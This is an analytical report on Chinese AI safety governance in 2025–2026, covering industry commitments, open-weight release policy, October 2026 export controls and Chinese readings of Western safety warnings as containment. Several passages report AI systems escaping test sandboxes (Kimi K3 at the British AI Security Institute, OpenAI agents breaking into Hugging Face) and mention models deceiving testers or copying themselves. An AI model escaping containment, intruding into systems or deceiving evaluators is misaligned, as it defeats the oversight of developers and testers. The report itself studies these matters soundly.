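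By the first quarter of 2026, according to AI Safety in China, safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform at WAIC on 19 July, and in August reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. More capable models probably explain part of the rise. Changing the version of an index can also change its scores, so treating the 2025 and 2026 figures as one trend would be unwise.

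The platform has two larger weaknesses. First, it tests open-weight models with the safeguards their developers released them with. Concordia found open-weight and closed models about equally safe in 2025, except in biology, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals. The real risk is then closer to the Capability Score alone. Second, loss of control is hard to measure with benchmarks. Concordia treats dishonesty as an early warning because a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions, but a model could answer honestly in a test and still behave differently with access to a company's servers.

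### What companies promised

The 17 companies that signed the Chinese industry alliance's commitments in December 2024 promised to have safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be open about how their models work, and advance research on frontier safety. China Daily noted that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cited these commitments.

CnAISDA presented a new version of the commitments at WAIC in July 2025. Concordia AI found the first five commitments unchanged. The sixth now included preventing risks in "frontier fields" and assessing misuse in high-risk situations, but it no longer mentioned agents or robots and did not define the frontier risks. A seventh committed signatories to international exchanges on safety. Five companies joined, none of them among China's leading developers of frontier models: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms company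 ZTE, and the security firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin.

DeepSeek signed the commitments in 2024 but was "conspicuously absent" from the second round, according to AI Frontiers. Concordia describes the five newcomers as joining the original 17 and doesn't mention anyone leaving, so DeepSeek may have failed to renew its commitments but not formally withdrawn them. This makes little practical difference, because CAICT has published only generic descriptions of 43 practices that companies use to carry out the commitments, and outsiders can't tell from these whether any particular company keeps them. In February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed a further set of commitments on agents.

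Companies including Zhipu made more demanding promises at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. They agreed to publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for intolerable risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. AI Frontiers wrote in October 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the agreement. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework resembles the documents they promised, but it is advice to developers in general and doesn't bind any company.

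### How much better is Western practice?

American developers publish much more. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares three companies' policies, which call for testing during training, before deployment and after release, and set conditions for stopping development if safeguards prove inadequate. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, credits Anthropic in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* with solid evaluations of whether its models can do AI research by themselves or scheme against their developers. It credits OpenAI with strong external testing.

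The policies themselves are much less impressive. Twelve company frameworks scored between 8 per cent (Cohere) and 34 per cent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 per cent, on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Many commitments were too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do or to check afterwards whether it had done it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had also found critical gaps in risk management across eight leading companies.

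Developers can also weaken their commitments. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asks Anthropic to restore the promises to pause that it diluted in the third version of its safety policy, and to replace qualitative thresholds with numerical ones. Critics could point to the weakened promises because Anthropic had published the originals. Most Chinese developers have published nothing comparable, so it is hard to tell whether their standards are rising or falling.

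### Foreign tests of Kimi K3

Foreign governments fill some of this gap. Chinese companies release many of their best models openly, so British and American testers can download and examine them without the developers' help.

In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed the sandbox in which the British AI Security Institute was testing it, The Straits Times reports. OpenAI's agents had escaped from theirs the month before, so the problem is not confined to one country's models. A model may bypass a barrier simply because this helps it finish a task, so the British result doesn't show that Kimi K3 was seeking freedom or power. Either way, the result is a concern for developers that rely on sandboxes for their own tests.

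A joint American and British evaluation found Kimi K3 roughly equal to American frontier models from about six months earlier, according to Lawfare. The Asia Society estimated a gap of two or three months, and the gap may vary by ability. If six months is about right for hacking, regulators have roughly that long between when an American company first reports a dangerous ability and when anyone can download a model that has it. Lawfare's writers, who had interviewed AI researchers in China, suspect that neither government will be happy once powerful hacking models are available to everyone.

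### ByteDance and Moonshot in October 2026

Two Chinese developers took more specific steps that autumn. On 13 October, Chinese media reported that Seed, ByteDance's AI research division, was setting up a department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness. Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险* says that the department's head, Yan Lin, reports directly to Wu Yonghui, who runs Seed. The department absorbs the Responsible AI team and some of the staff who worked on chat models. Its tasks include making agents safer, preventing misuse in CBRN fields, writing rules for model behaviour, training models to follow them and monitoring risks.

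This is a different unit from the data and safety department that TechNode reported in August. The new unit is much closer to what American laboratories call a safety team, and it is inside the organisation that trains the models. Chinese developers have usually left such work to corporate compliance staff, who may learn of a model's abilities only when it is nearly finished.

The newspaper The Paper called Seed the first frontier laboratory in China with such a department, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026). That may be true of companies, but the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which also builds models, already had a safety centre. The News International's *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* reports that Seed was recruiting ten researchers, mainly in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, and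 promised them computing power comparable to that of its frontier-model teams. Ten is a small number for a company of ByteDance's size, but the computing power may matter more, since realistic tests of agents need a lot of it. Seed also said it would seek independent validation from universities and other institutions, and publishing their findings would be a real change.

When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said it had removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the environments in which the model practised tasks, while keeping general coding skills. The company said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0 per cent, compared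 with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures.

The filtered model still did better than its predecessor, so Moonshot slowed the growth of its models' hacking ability without stopping it. No outsider had verified the scores. Filtering suits an open-weight model because a user can train away a refusal fairly easily, but would have to teach the model any hacking skill it never learned. Moonshot's two scores don't show how hard that would be with a model that already codes well. The company planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

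## Why does China release model weights openly, and how does it weigh the risks?

Moonshot had to remove hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights, because it could not control other people's copies afterwards. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse, suspend accounts, improve safeguards quickly or switch the model off. Once the weights are public, users can copy, alter and share them, and neither the developer nor a regulator can see where they went. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Gu Lingyun of Peking University raised this worry in May 2026 at a roundtable held by the Intellectual Property Court of China's Supreme People's Court.

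Users can run an open-weight model on their own machines and adapt it to their own tasks. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, explains that this gives businesses more control over their data and costs. Outsiders can also test what the model does, but they can't fully trace what it learned from. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), this is because most Chinese developers keep their training data and training code private.

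Open weights can help defenders too. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, because restricted American models had proved less useful. Defenders need to show a model the attacker's code and ask how it works, but an attacker might ask much the same question, and a model that refuses both can't help in an emergency. Criminals can also download GLM-5.2, so this one case doesn't show whether open release helps defenders more than attackers.

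### What the state gains

Cheung and Wang see open weights mainly as a response to China's shortage of computing power. In the leaked record of his May meeting with investors, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said China had 5 per cent of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. In 2025 America's four biggest technology firms put $350 billion or more into AI, while comparable Chinese firms put in less than $40 billion. If developers around the world download a Chinese model and improve it, China benefits from work it didn't pay for.

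Open release also helps Chinese chipmakers, who can tune their hardware to a popular model as soon as its weights are public. Liang said domestic products were quickly eroding the advantage Nvidia gets from CUDA, the software that ties many AI developers to its chips. But he thought it took four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's.

Another reason is independence from foreign suppliers. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, and his co-author Xu Lei argue that a foreign closed model sends data out of the country, is outside Chinese oversight and can be cut off at any time. A domestic closed model solves the first two problems, but its users still depend on the company that runs it. Cheung and Wang add that government, banks and the military can run a model offline and train it on classified data only if they have the weights. This is a stronger argument for giving the weights to the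 Chinese state than for giving them to everyone, since a ministry could obtain them under a private licence.

Chinese officials also present open models as help for poorer countries, and 29 countries became founding members of WAICO in July 2026. A free model does save a country the cost of training one. In 2025 downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones for the first time, and Alibaba's Qwen has more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face. Zhang calls open models a "digital public good", but he also sees a return for China, because he expects countries that adopt them to accept Chinese technical standards and governance norms too. He considers this more persuasive than exporting rules alone. *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026), a podcast episode from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), leaves open how far these models are global public goods.

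American law has made open release easier. A US rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights, and the government withdrew it before it took effect. Chinese legal scholars noticed that Washington could therefore do little to stop published models from spreading worldwide. By July 2026 people in Washington were discussing bans on open models by country of origin, so this advantage may not last.

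### What companies gain

Zhipu kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but changed its mind after DeepSeek released R1, the open reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said the company realised it could become well known by publishing a model and still earn money by selling access to it. He also said that Americans "just don't accept your API" when the seller is Chinese. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software use a model that stays on the provider's servers. American customers who don't trust a Chinese company with their data can download an open model and run it themselves.

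Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, adds that open releases help start-ups attract investors and talent. He also says that open weights let other companies serve the models, which helps start-ups with few chips, since they struggle to serve millions of users while training their next model.

Companies with different businesses make different choices about releasing weights. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba can serve customers through its own large cloud business, and in early 2026 it offered the strongest Qwen 3.6 model only through its API. Chinese media had reported in January that Alibaba's technical team wanted to publish weights in full, while management cared more about API revenue. Alibaba then published the weights of its top Qwen 3.8 models and, like Moonshot, sought a share of what other companies earn by hosting them. The companies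 didn't need a government order to make any of these decisions, and they don't need one to keep their next models closed.

### Two kinds of flawed safeguard

TC260's third framework criticizes both open and closed models without saying which kind is safer. Besides the problems with open models already described, it says that users of closed models can't adjust the safeguards, and that these safeguards are bad at telling one situation from another. The Hugging Face case fits this criticism well. The faults of open models are more serious, though, because a developer can correct an overcautious closed model the next day but can't correct every copy of a dangerous open one.

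A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of today's best models changes little. He argued that few people have enough computing power to run them on a scale that would threaten China, and that the United States, which does, already has stronger models. Webster likewise notes that the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. This argument is reasonable for mass use, but less reassuring about a gang that rents a few machines for a week to attack one hospital, or someone who needs a single correct answer on how to grow a pathogen. The engineer was also talking about threats to China, and a model can do harm elsewhere.

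Some legal scholars want firmer limits. Huang Li proposes a negative list of models that no one may open-source. It would bar the release of weights that could help someone work out how to synthesise components of biological or chemical weapons, or that could be used to find system vulnerabilities. The weapons clause resembles what many Western safety researchers ask for, but the vulnerabilities clause would be very strict, since any good coding model can find some software flaws, and it would have kept GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face.

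Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed a more flexible scheme at the court's roundtable. Developers would file basic open-source technology with regulators. Frontier technology would face a security assessment and export controls, and core technology that bears on national security would in principle stay closed. Chinese writers call such a system "tiered governance" (分级管理). Chen's scheme doesn't settle the hardest question, which is what puts a model in the top tier.

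### From Kimi K3 to GLM-5.3

The government was already considering limits before the summer's big releases. Cheung and Wang cite a Reuters report of 7 July 2026 that the Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss restricting the most advanced models. Officials at those meetings also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence, so they were considering how to protect China's secrets as well as how to prevent misuse.

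Moonshot released Kimi K3 nine days later. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed open weights for such a capable model. Moonshot uploaded the weights on 27 July, a day early. By then Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining the reasoning behind tiered governance to a general audience.

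Zhipu was more cautious with its next model, GLM-5.3. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reported that Zhipu launched it on 14 August as an update focused on coding, long tasks and cybersecurity. At first, customers could use it only through Zhipu's own products and API. Zhipu said the model's hacking skills had improved faster than expected and that it would hold back the weights for about two weeks of safety evaluation and hardening.

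My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* gives Zhipu's own figures. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, up from 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2. On another test, ExploitGym, it completed 105 tasks within a two-hour limit, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2. Zhipu also worked with Chinese security teams, using its systems to search real open-source software, and reported 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects. It had publicly disclosed 53 of them by the model's launch.

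Zhipu then published the weights. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) reports that the licence requires some large companies that host the model to pass a security review by Zhipu. That gives Zhipu some influence over law-abiding businesses, but not over criminals, who will ignore the licence.

The delay was a real precaution that gave maintainers of the affected software a little time. But two weeks is short when thousands of reported flaws are still secret and many are presumably unrepaired. Users could also undo the "hardening" if it mainly meant teaching the model to refuse more requests.

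Another difficulty is that a safety test before release measures only what a model can do at the time, and someone else's training might later take it well past that level. Zhipu made GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, and got the improvement from more training on practice tasks. Another organisation with enough computing power and skill could try the same thing.

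### The October export controls

On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed, in Announcement No. 48, adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Of the 40, 23 concern AI. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, counts six of these as prohibited and 17 as restricted. The public could comment until 15 November. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the international law firm Akin, still described the additions as proposals on 20 November.

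One part of the announcement took effect at once. Anyone who exports a technology on the draft list must first register with the Ministry of Commerce. 經濟通's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) summarises the official text, which covers exporters who do any of the following:

- transfer ownership of the technology abroad
- license technology in China for use abroad
- let ownership or control of it pass to a foreign entity
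- export it in any other way for which the ministry requires registration

Exporters must fill in a form naming the recipient, the country, the technology, its use and the expected value. The form is poorly suited to weights posted online for anyone to download, since there may be no contract or known recipient. ChinaTalk notes that the form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, and that question may be meant for open releases.

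A model's weights, source code and design would need an export licence if the model used at least 10²⁶ calculations in training, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on a recognised measure. By ChinaTalk's count, no released Chinese model had reached the training threshold by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth of that amount. Four models, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max, had at least two trillion parameters. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) ties the parameter threshold to models trained on "important data", but both law firms treat the data rule as separate.

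Open-source developers get generous exceptions. The controls don't apply to AI technology that is already public, and the ministry promises "automatic" licences to companies that want to open-source restricted technology. Foreign customers may keep using restricted models through APIs and apps. Installing a restricted model abroad counts as an export, but a Chinese company could get an automatic licence to install one in its own foreign data centre.

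The ministry gives safety as its first reason for the proposed export controls. It argues that non-state actors could use AI-written malware to attack critical infrastructure, and that the controls will help keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. In a fuller Chinese version of its answers to journalists, the ministry also says it wants to prevent technology from getting out of control or spreading improperly.

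A commentary in HK01 barely mentions safety. It says China has moved from fearing that others will cut off its supplies to protecting its own "family assets" (家底), and it welcomes the export controls as leverage against the United States. The rest of the list supports the view that the controls protect commercial interests, because it includes advanced solar cells and gene therapy platforms, which pose no risk of escaping human control. But commercial protection doesn't explain the ban on exporting AI that writes evasive malware. ChinaTalk sensibly distinguishes between entries, arguing that the rules on frontier models and chips mainly protect intellectual property while those on hacking mainly protect the state.

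How much the controls will slow open releases depends on how the automatic licences work. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* explains that China has used such licences for imported goods since 2004, usually with a wait of ten working days, but has no established procedure for technology exports. He thinks the ministries want to monitor releases for now, though they could later use the same system to delay or block them. Early signs support this view. On 20 October DeepSeek published DeepInfer, a system for running models more efficiently. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* reports that two days later Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed their open-source releases and overseas licensing. But Yuyuan Tantian belongs to a state broadcaster, so it may have publicised these cases because they went smoothly.

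### Will China close its models?

Webster, who edits DigiChina, warned in August against predicting a crackdown. He doubts that fear of dissidents would cause one, because people in China who want to reach a large audience must use platforms that verify their identity and monitor what they post, whichever model they used to write it. He takes the risk of cyberattacks more seriously, but thinks a model alone doesn't create a new threat. An attacker also needs skill, computing power and a reason to attack China, and the most capable attackers can already break into systems there.

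Webster thinks leaders might worry more if someone demonstrated that a model could help create a pathogen. Even then, they could require developers to filter training data or strengthen refusals instead of banning open weights. Officials may also be counting on the best Chinese models trailing American ones. If the gap is about six months, American developers should encounter new dangers first, which would give Beijing time to stop a release.

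This last argument works only if trouble with American models leads China to hold back. The July intrusion at Hugging Face was an early test. American AI agents had just shown what such systems could do, and Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights that same month, though officials may have judged K3 too weak to do the same. Officials also learn little about misuse from the lag. An American company can watch for abuse of its closed model, so the absence of a disaster there doesn't show what would happen if anyone could download a similar model.

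Cheung and Wang expect tiered regulation to deal with the remaining risks, and the October draft has moved in that direction. The draft is also consistent with Webster's expectation that Beijing would look for a balance, because it makes open release the easy route. The rules could matter more as models grow, since Alibaba plans models of five to ten trillion parameters. A company might also decide that it can earn more by offering its best model only through an API, and foreign users would then lose access to the weights without any change in policy.

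### Which capability would be too dangerous to publish?

The October draft specifies whether a Chinese developer may publish a new model's weights abroad if pre-release testing reveals certain dangers, but leaves this unresolved for others.

| What the developer finds | Status in the draft | Could it still publish the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes malware that evades defences and can attack critical systems | Prohibited above set thresholds | Apparently not |
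| It finds software flaws above set benchmarks | Restricted | Yes, with an automatic licence |
| It has two trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking | Restricted | Yes, with an automatic licence |
| It can help someone make a biological or chemical weapon | No AI entry in Akin's summary | Yes, unless another rule applies |
| It deceives the people testing it | No AI entry in Akin's summary | Yes, unless another rule applies |

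Malware is therefore the clearest case of a capability that could justify withholding a model. Colville says this entry also mentions sandbox escape and self-copying, so it covers part of what researchers mean by loss of control. But it is unclear whether the ban would apply to a general model that can write good malware or only to tools built for that purpose. Jincheng Tongda & Neal suggest that a system's design and main use may matter, in which case a model like Kimi K3 could fall outside the ban even if it were very good at hacking.

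The gap on weapons is odd, because the same draft prohibits exporting techniques that make pathogens more dangerous, but nothing in its AI entries would stop a company from publishing a model that people could use to learn those techniques.

The general tests for frontier models are poor measures of danger. GLM-5.3, whose hacking ability worried its own developer, has about 744 billion parameters, well under the two-trillion threshold. The rankings that count towards the top-ten test include safety performance, so a model could need a licence because it was one of the safest in the world. Such a rule makes sense for keeping track of China's best technology, but not for keeping dangerous models off the internet. Export controls also don't govern who may download a model inside China.

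China's position is coherent as industrial policy. The state encourages companies to publish most models, keeps a record of the best ones and can step in later. This works as a safety policy only if someone checks models for dangerous capabilities before release and has the authority to block them. Under the October rules, exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, so the company that wants to publish a model is also responsible for identifying any reason not to.

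## Why do many in China see Western safety warnings as containment?

When China's Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on AI in October 2026, it gave safety as its first reason. A month earlier, Chinese newspapers had accused American executives of using safety as a cover for keeping technology from a rival. Their accusation rests on three premises:

1. American companies that warn of an AI catastrophe also want their government to keep advanced chips from China.
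2. A slowdown would freeze the present order, in which America leads.
3. Americans and their allies would write the rules without China, which would then have to live with them.

Some critics believe the warnings are a pretext, while others believe only that acting on them would hold China back, even if they are sincere. The second view requires much less evidence because it doesn't depend on the motives of American executives.

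### September 2026

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, having companies in democracies agree on standards and limits on the pace of progress, and seeking coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei also wanted Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to stop smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026), which carries the Global Times's reporting, quotes his prediction that these measures would slow China "enough to widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the call for a slower pace.

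The Global Times, a nationalist state tabloid, answered the next day. Its editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" that was "packed with containment provisions targeting China", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). But the newspaper also warned that shutting China out would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development", according to CNA.

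China Daily, the state's English-language newspaper for foreigners, followed on 14 September with the phrase "coordinated play". It compared the three companies' plan to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, China Daily saw three aims behind the plan: to blunt China's advance, to get friendlier policies at home, and to keep investors keen on American AI. The editorial still ended by asking the two countries to cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone".

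Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" on the same day. On 15 September he called for prompt safeguards against AI getting out of control. The two statements are compatible because he objected mainly to who would be in charge. He said, according to ETV Bharat, that "no single country or enterprise" could find effective solutions alone and that the United Nations should play the main role.

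Some of what was reported as reaction to Amodei's proposal concerned a different dispute. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) presents a Commerce Ministry remark about American "technological hegemony" as a reply to Amodei, but KPBS reports that the ministry was answering an American security advisory issued a few days before his essay. The advisory accused Chinese developers of "distilling" American models, or copying their abilities by training on their answers. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) wrongly attributes the words "Cold War playbook" to Xi. They came from a newspaper editorial, and Xi said nothing so hostile about the proposal in any of his reported remarks that month.

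### American models as the threat

State Security Minister Chen Yixin published his article on 13 September, the day of the Global Times editorial. He sees American AI itself as a danger to China. 金融界 reproduces much of the article, where he says that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber mark a new phase of hacking in which AI finds software flaws on an industrial scale, automatically links them into attacks, and fights other AI. He writes that some countries and organisations can already do this, and that this puts China's critical infrastructure at serious risk.

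Most of the other risks he lists also involve enemies. He warns that hostile forces use fake videos and automated commenters to spread political rumours, that foreign spies use AI to collect secrets, and that careless Chinese users give data to foreign chatbots. Chen sees the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran as evidence that AI now plays a leading role on the battlefield. Under the fourth risk, he accuses "certain countries" of invoking national security to blacklist companies, control technology, monopolise standards and build closed systems. Chen therefore counts containment as one of the dangers of AI. TC260's framework similarly lists being cut off from chip supplies as a risk.

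According to Lianhe Zaobao, his remedies include party leadership, a platform for supervising AI safety, research on domestic chips and more international cooperation. China Daily headlined its English report on the article *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), which is much milder than the article's list of hostile forces.

Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, reads the article as a red line Chen drew before the AI talks due later that month. World Journal's *中國國安部長警告* (2026) relays his comments from The New York Times. Gao thinks Beijing approaches AI safety as a contest with adversaries and won't give up data sovereignty or political security for an international agreement. He may be right about the Ministry of State Security, whose job is to look for adversaries. His view fits the CAC less well, since it published a framework the next day that treats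 models' own misbehaviour as a danger.

Chen's fears are also hard to reconcile with the containment argument. If the next American model could break into Chinese power stations more cheaply than the last, China would benefit from delaying it. Chinese officials could reasonably welcome Amodei's slowdown and reject only his chip controls, but in September the state newspapers treated both as a single plan.

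### Older forms of the argument

There were already some grounds for this suspicion in March 2023, when campaigners published an open letter calling for a pause on training AI models stronger than GPT-4. Elon Musk signed it and announced his own AI company four months later, so a Chinese reader could easily conclude that he wanted time to catch up. But the pause would have done little to contain China. No Chinese company then had a model as strong as GPT-4, so the pause would have stopped OpenAI and let Chinese developers close some of the gap.

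Chinese critics have some basis for linking Western safety warnings to containment. When the US first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, before most of this debate, it cited weapons, military decision-making and human rights abuses, not runaway AI. Chip controls and AI safety became more closely linked after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Soon afterwards, in ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Amodei discussed both export controls and how readily DeepSeek gave out information about bioweapons. He compared powerful AI to a country of ten million Nobel laureates and said it would bring power in intelligence and defence, including control of drone swarms. For someone who believes this, keeping chips from a rival is both a safety measure and a military one.

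This reasoning predates the debate over AI safety. When the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, Beijing denounced it as a way for them to keep their nuclear monopoly. China tested its own bomb a year later, and in 1992 joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises it as one of five nuclear-weapon states. On climate change, China has long argued that countries that industrialised first should bear more of the burden, because equal limits would hold back those that industrialised later. One can hold either position and still accept that fallout and warming are harmful. The nuclear case also suggests that China may accept limits on a dangerous technology more readily once it has caught up with the countries that propose them.

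### Scholars and newspaper experts

The Global Times quoted several experts who support its position, but it selected them itself, and most work on telecoms or trade. Ma Jihua, a telecoms specialist, said of American companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) also quotes Li Yong, a trade researcher, who thinks talk of runaway AI gives companies a face-saving excuse for investments that haven't produced a decisive lead.

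The two experts whose work is closest to AI made narrower points. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. This competition gives the company a commercial interest in restricting them. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said technology companies gain in the short term by making AI seem more powerful and dangerous than it is. He argued that once people believe AI will decide national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

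Some of China's leading scientists accept only part of this suspicion. Gong Ke distrusts the companies' motives but still wants strict safety rules. Scientists who signed joint warnings with Western colleagues evidently don't think such warnings are always a trick, though they had helped draft several of them and so weren't being asked to accept rules written without them. Brian Tse of Concordia AI goes further, telling Reuters that "Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI risks" but differ over how to frame and rank them. Tse heads an organisation that promotes cooperation, so he has reason to stress agreement.

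Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek engineer, shares the state media's distrust of Anthropic. But the state media don't always mock caution. Seven months before its editorial, China Daily published Zeng Yi's "Better slow than sorry" discussion of superintelligence.

### Do the premises hold?

The first premise is true of Anthropic. *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* (Jones, 2025) reports that the company asked the White House in March 2025 to tighten chip controls. That December, Chhabra (2025), who runs Anthropic's national security policy, told the Senate that China meaningfully lagged only in computing power. Chip controls would thus hit China where it is weakest. But the premise isn't true of American industry as a whole. Jones contrasts Anthropic with Microsoft and Nvidia, which took a different view of the controls. Many Western scientists who warn of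 catastrophe also have no AI company to protect.

Whether the second premise is true depends on who slows down. Suppose American and Chinese developers each normally advance one step a month, and the Chinese developers start the year six steps behind.

| What happens during the year | American steps | Chinese steps | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Only the Americans halve their pace | 6 | 12 | None |
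| Both halve their pace | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| The Americans halve theirs, and chip controls cut China's to a quarter | 6 | 3 | 9 |

A slowdown by American companies alone would help China, which is why Leavy (2026) could call the plan *a gift to China*, but the chip controls would preserve or widen the gap. Amodei's critics in Beijing are right that he hoped for something like the last row. He wrote that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

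The calculation is less simple in practice. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes China's strategy as "fast follow", which means accepting a lag of a year or two in models while building up its chip industry and leading in applications. If Chinese developers learn a lot from American models, slower progress in America would slow them as well. The effect of export controls is also hard to isolate. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the shortage of computing power at Chinese laboratories to both export controls and limited capital.

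The record on the third premise is mixed. In Amodei's second step, companies in democracies would set standards among themselves. This leaves China out by design, although he says the steps needn't happen in strict order. Britain invited China to its 2023 summit, but the network of safety institutes that formed a year later didn't include it. The companies' standards wouldn't bind a Chinese company at home, but they could affect it if foreign governments required them of every model sold in their markets, or if a later treaty copied them. Beijing doesn't object to delay in itself. According to CNA, Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months in 2023 while the CAC finished its own rules.

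Even if all three premises were true, they wouldn't prove that the warnings are a pretext. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he was working on AI's risks as early as 2016, long before Chinese models troubled American companies. His timing is easier to question, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. But he could be right about the danger even if he is self-interested. On the day of China Daily's editorial, TC260 published its own concern about AI that improves itself. Amodei gave the same process as a reason for slowing down, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*.

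The American government's behaviour doesn't fit a coordinated plan very well. Donald Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. The Global Times answered that the companies wanting to slow down and the officials refusing to do so were both trying to contain China. Both do want America to stay ahead. But if warning about AI and dismissing the warnings both count as containment, the theory gives no way to judge whether the warnings are sincere.

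### How Western advocates reply

Amodei argues for combining caution with chip controls because a country well ahead can spend some months on safety without losing first place, whereas two evenly matched countries would each be afraid to stop. He told CBS that the "toughest dilemma" in his plan was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down. He also argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, even if there is no risk of runaway AI, and this argument is openly about containing China.

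Other Western writers accept the export controls but not the tone. thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with Amodei about the controls but doubts that "an aggressively adversarial framing" leads to good outcomes. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, thinks America can't simply stop while China continues, but he finds that the danger of a Chinese lead has been asserted more than demonstrated. He asks how China would react if America gained an overwhelming advantage, and why anyone should assume that Americans would still control AI powerful enough to provide it.

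In November Amodei restated his third step as coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". The United States and the Soviet Union managed a similar combination, signing arms control treaties while Washington and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc. But by then the two sides had roughly equal nuclear arsenals, and the treaties limited both. Under an agreement on the pace of AI, China would have to slow down while it is behind, at the request of people who say they want the gap to grow. Reporting dangerous incidents to each other would be a much smaller concession, since a country can do that without accepting second place.

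## Are people in China less worried about AI, and does culture explain it?

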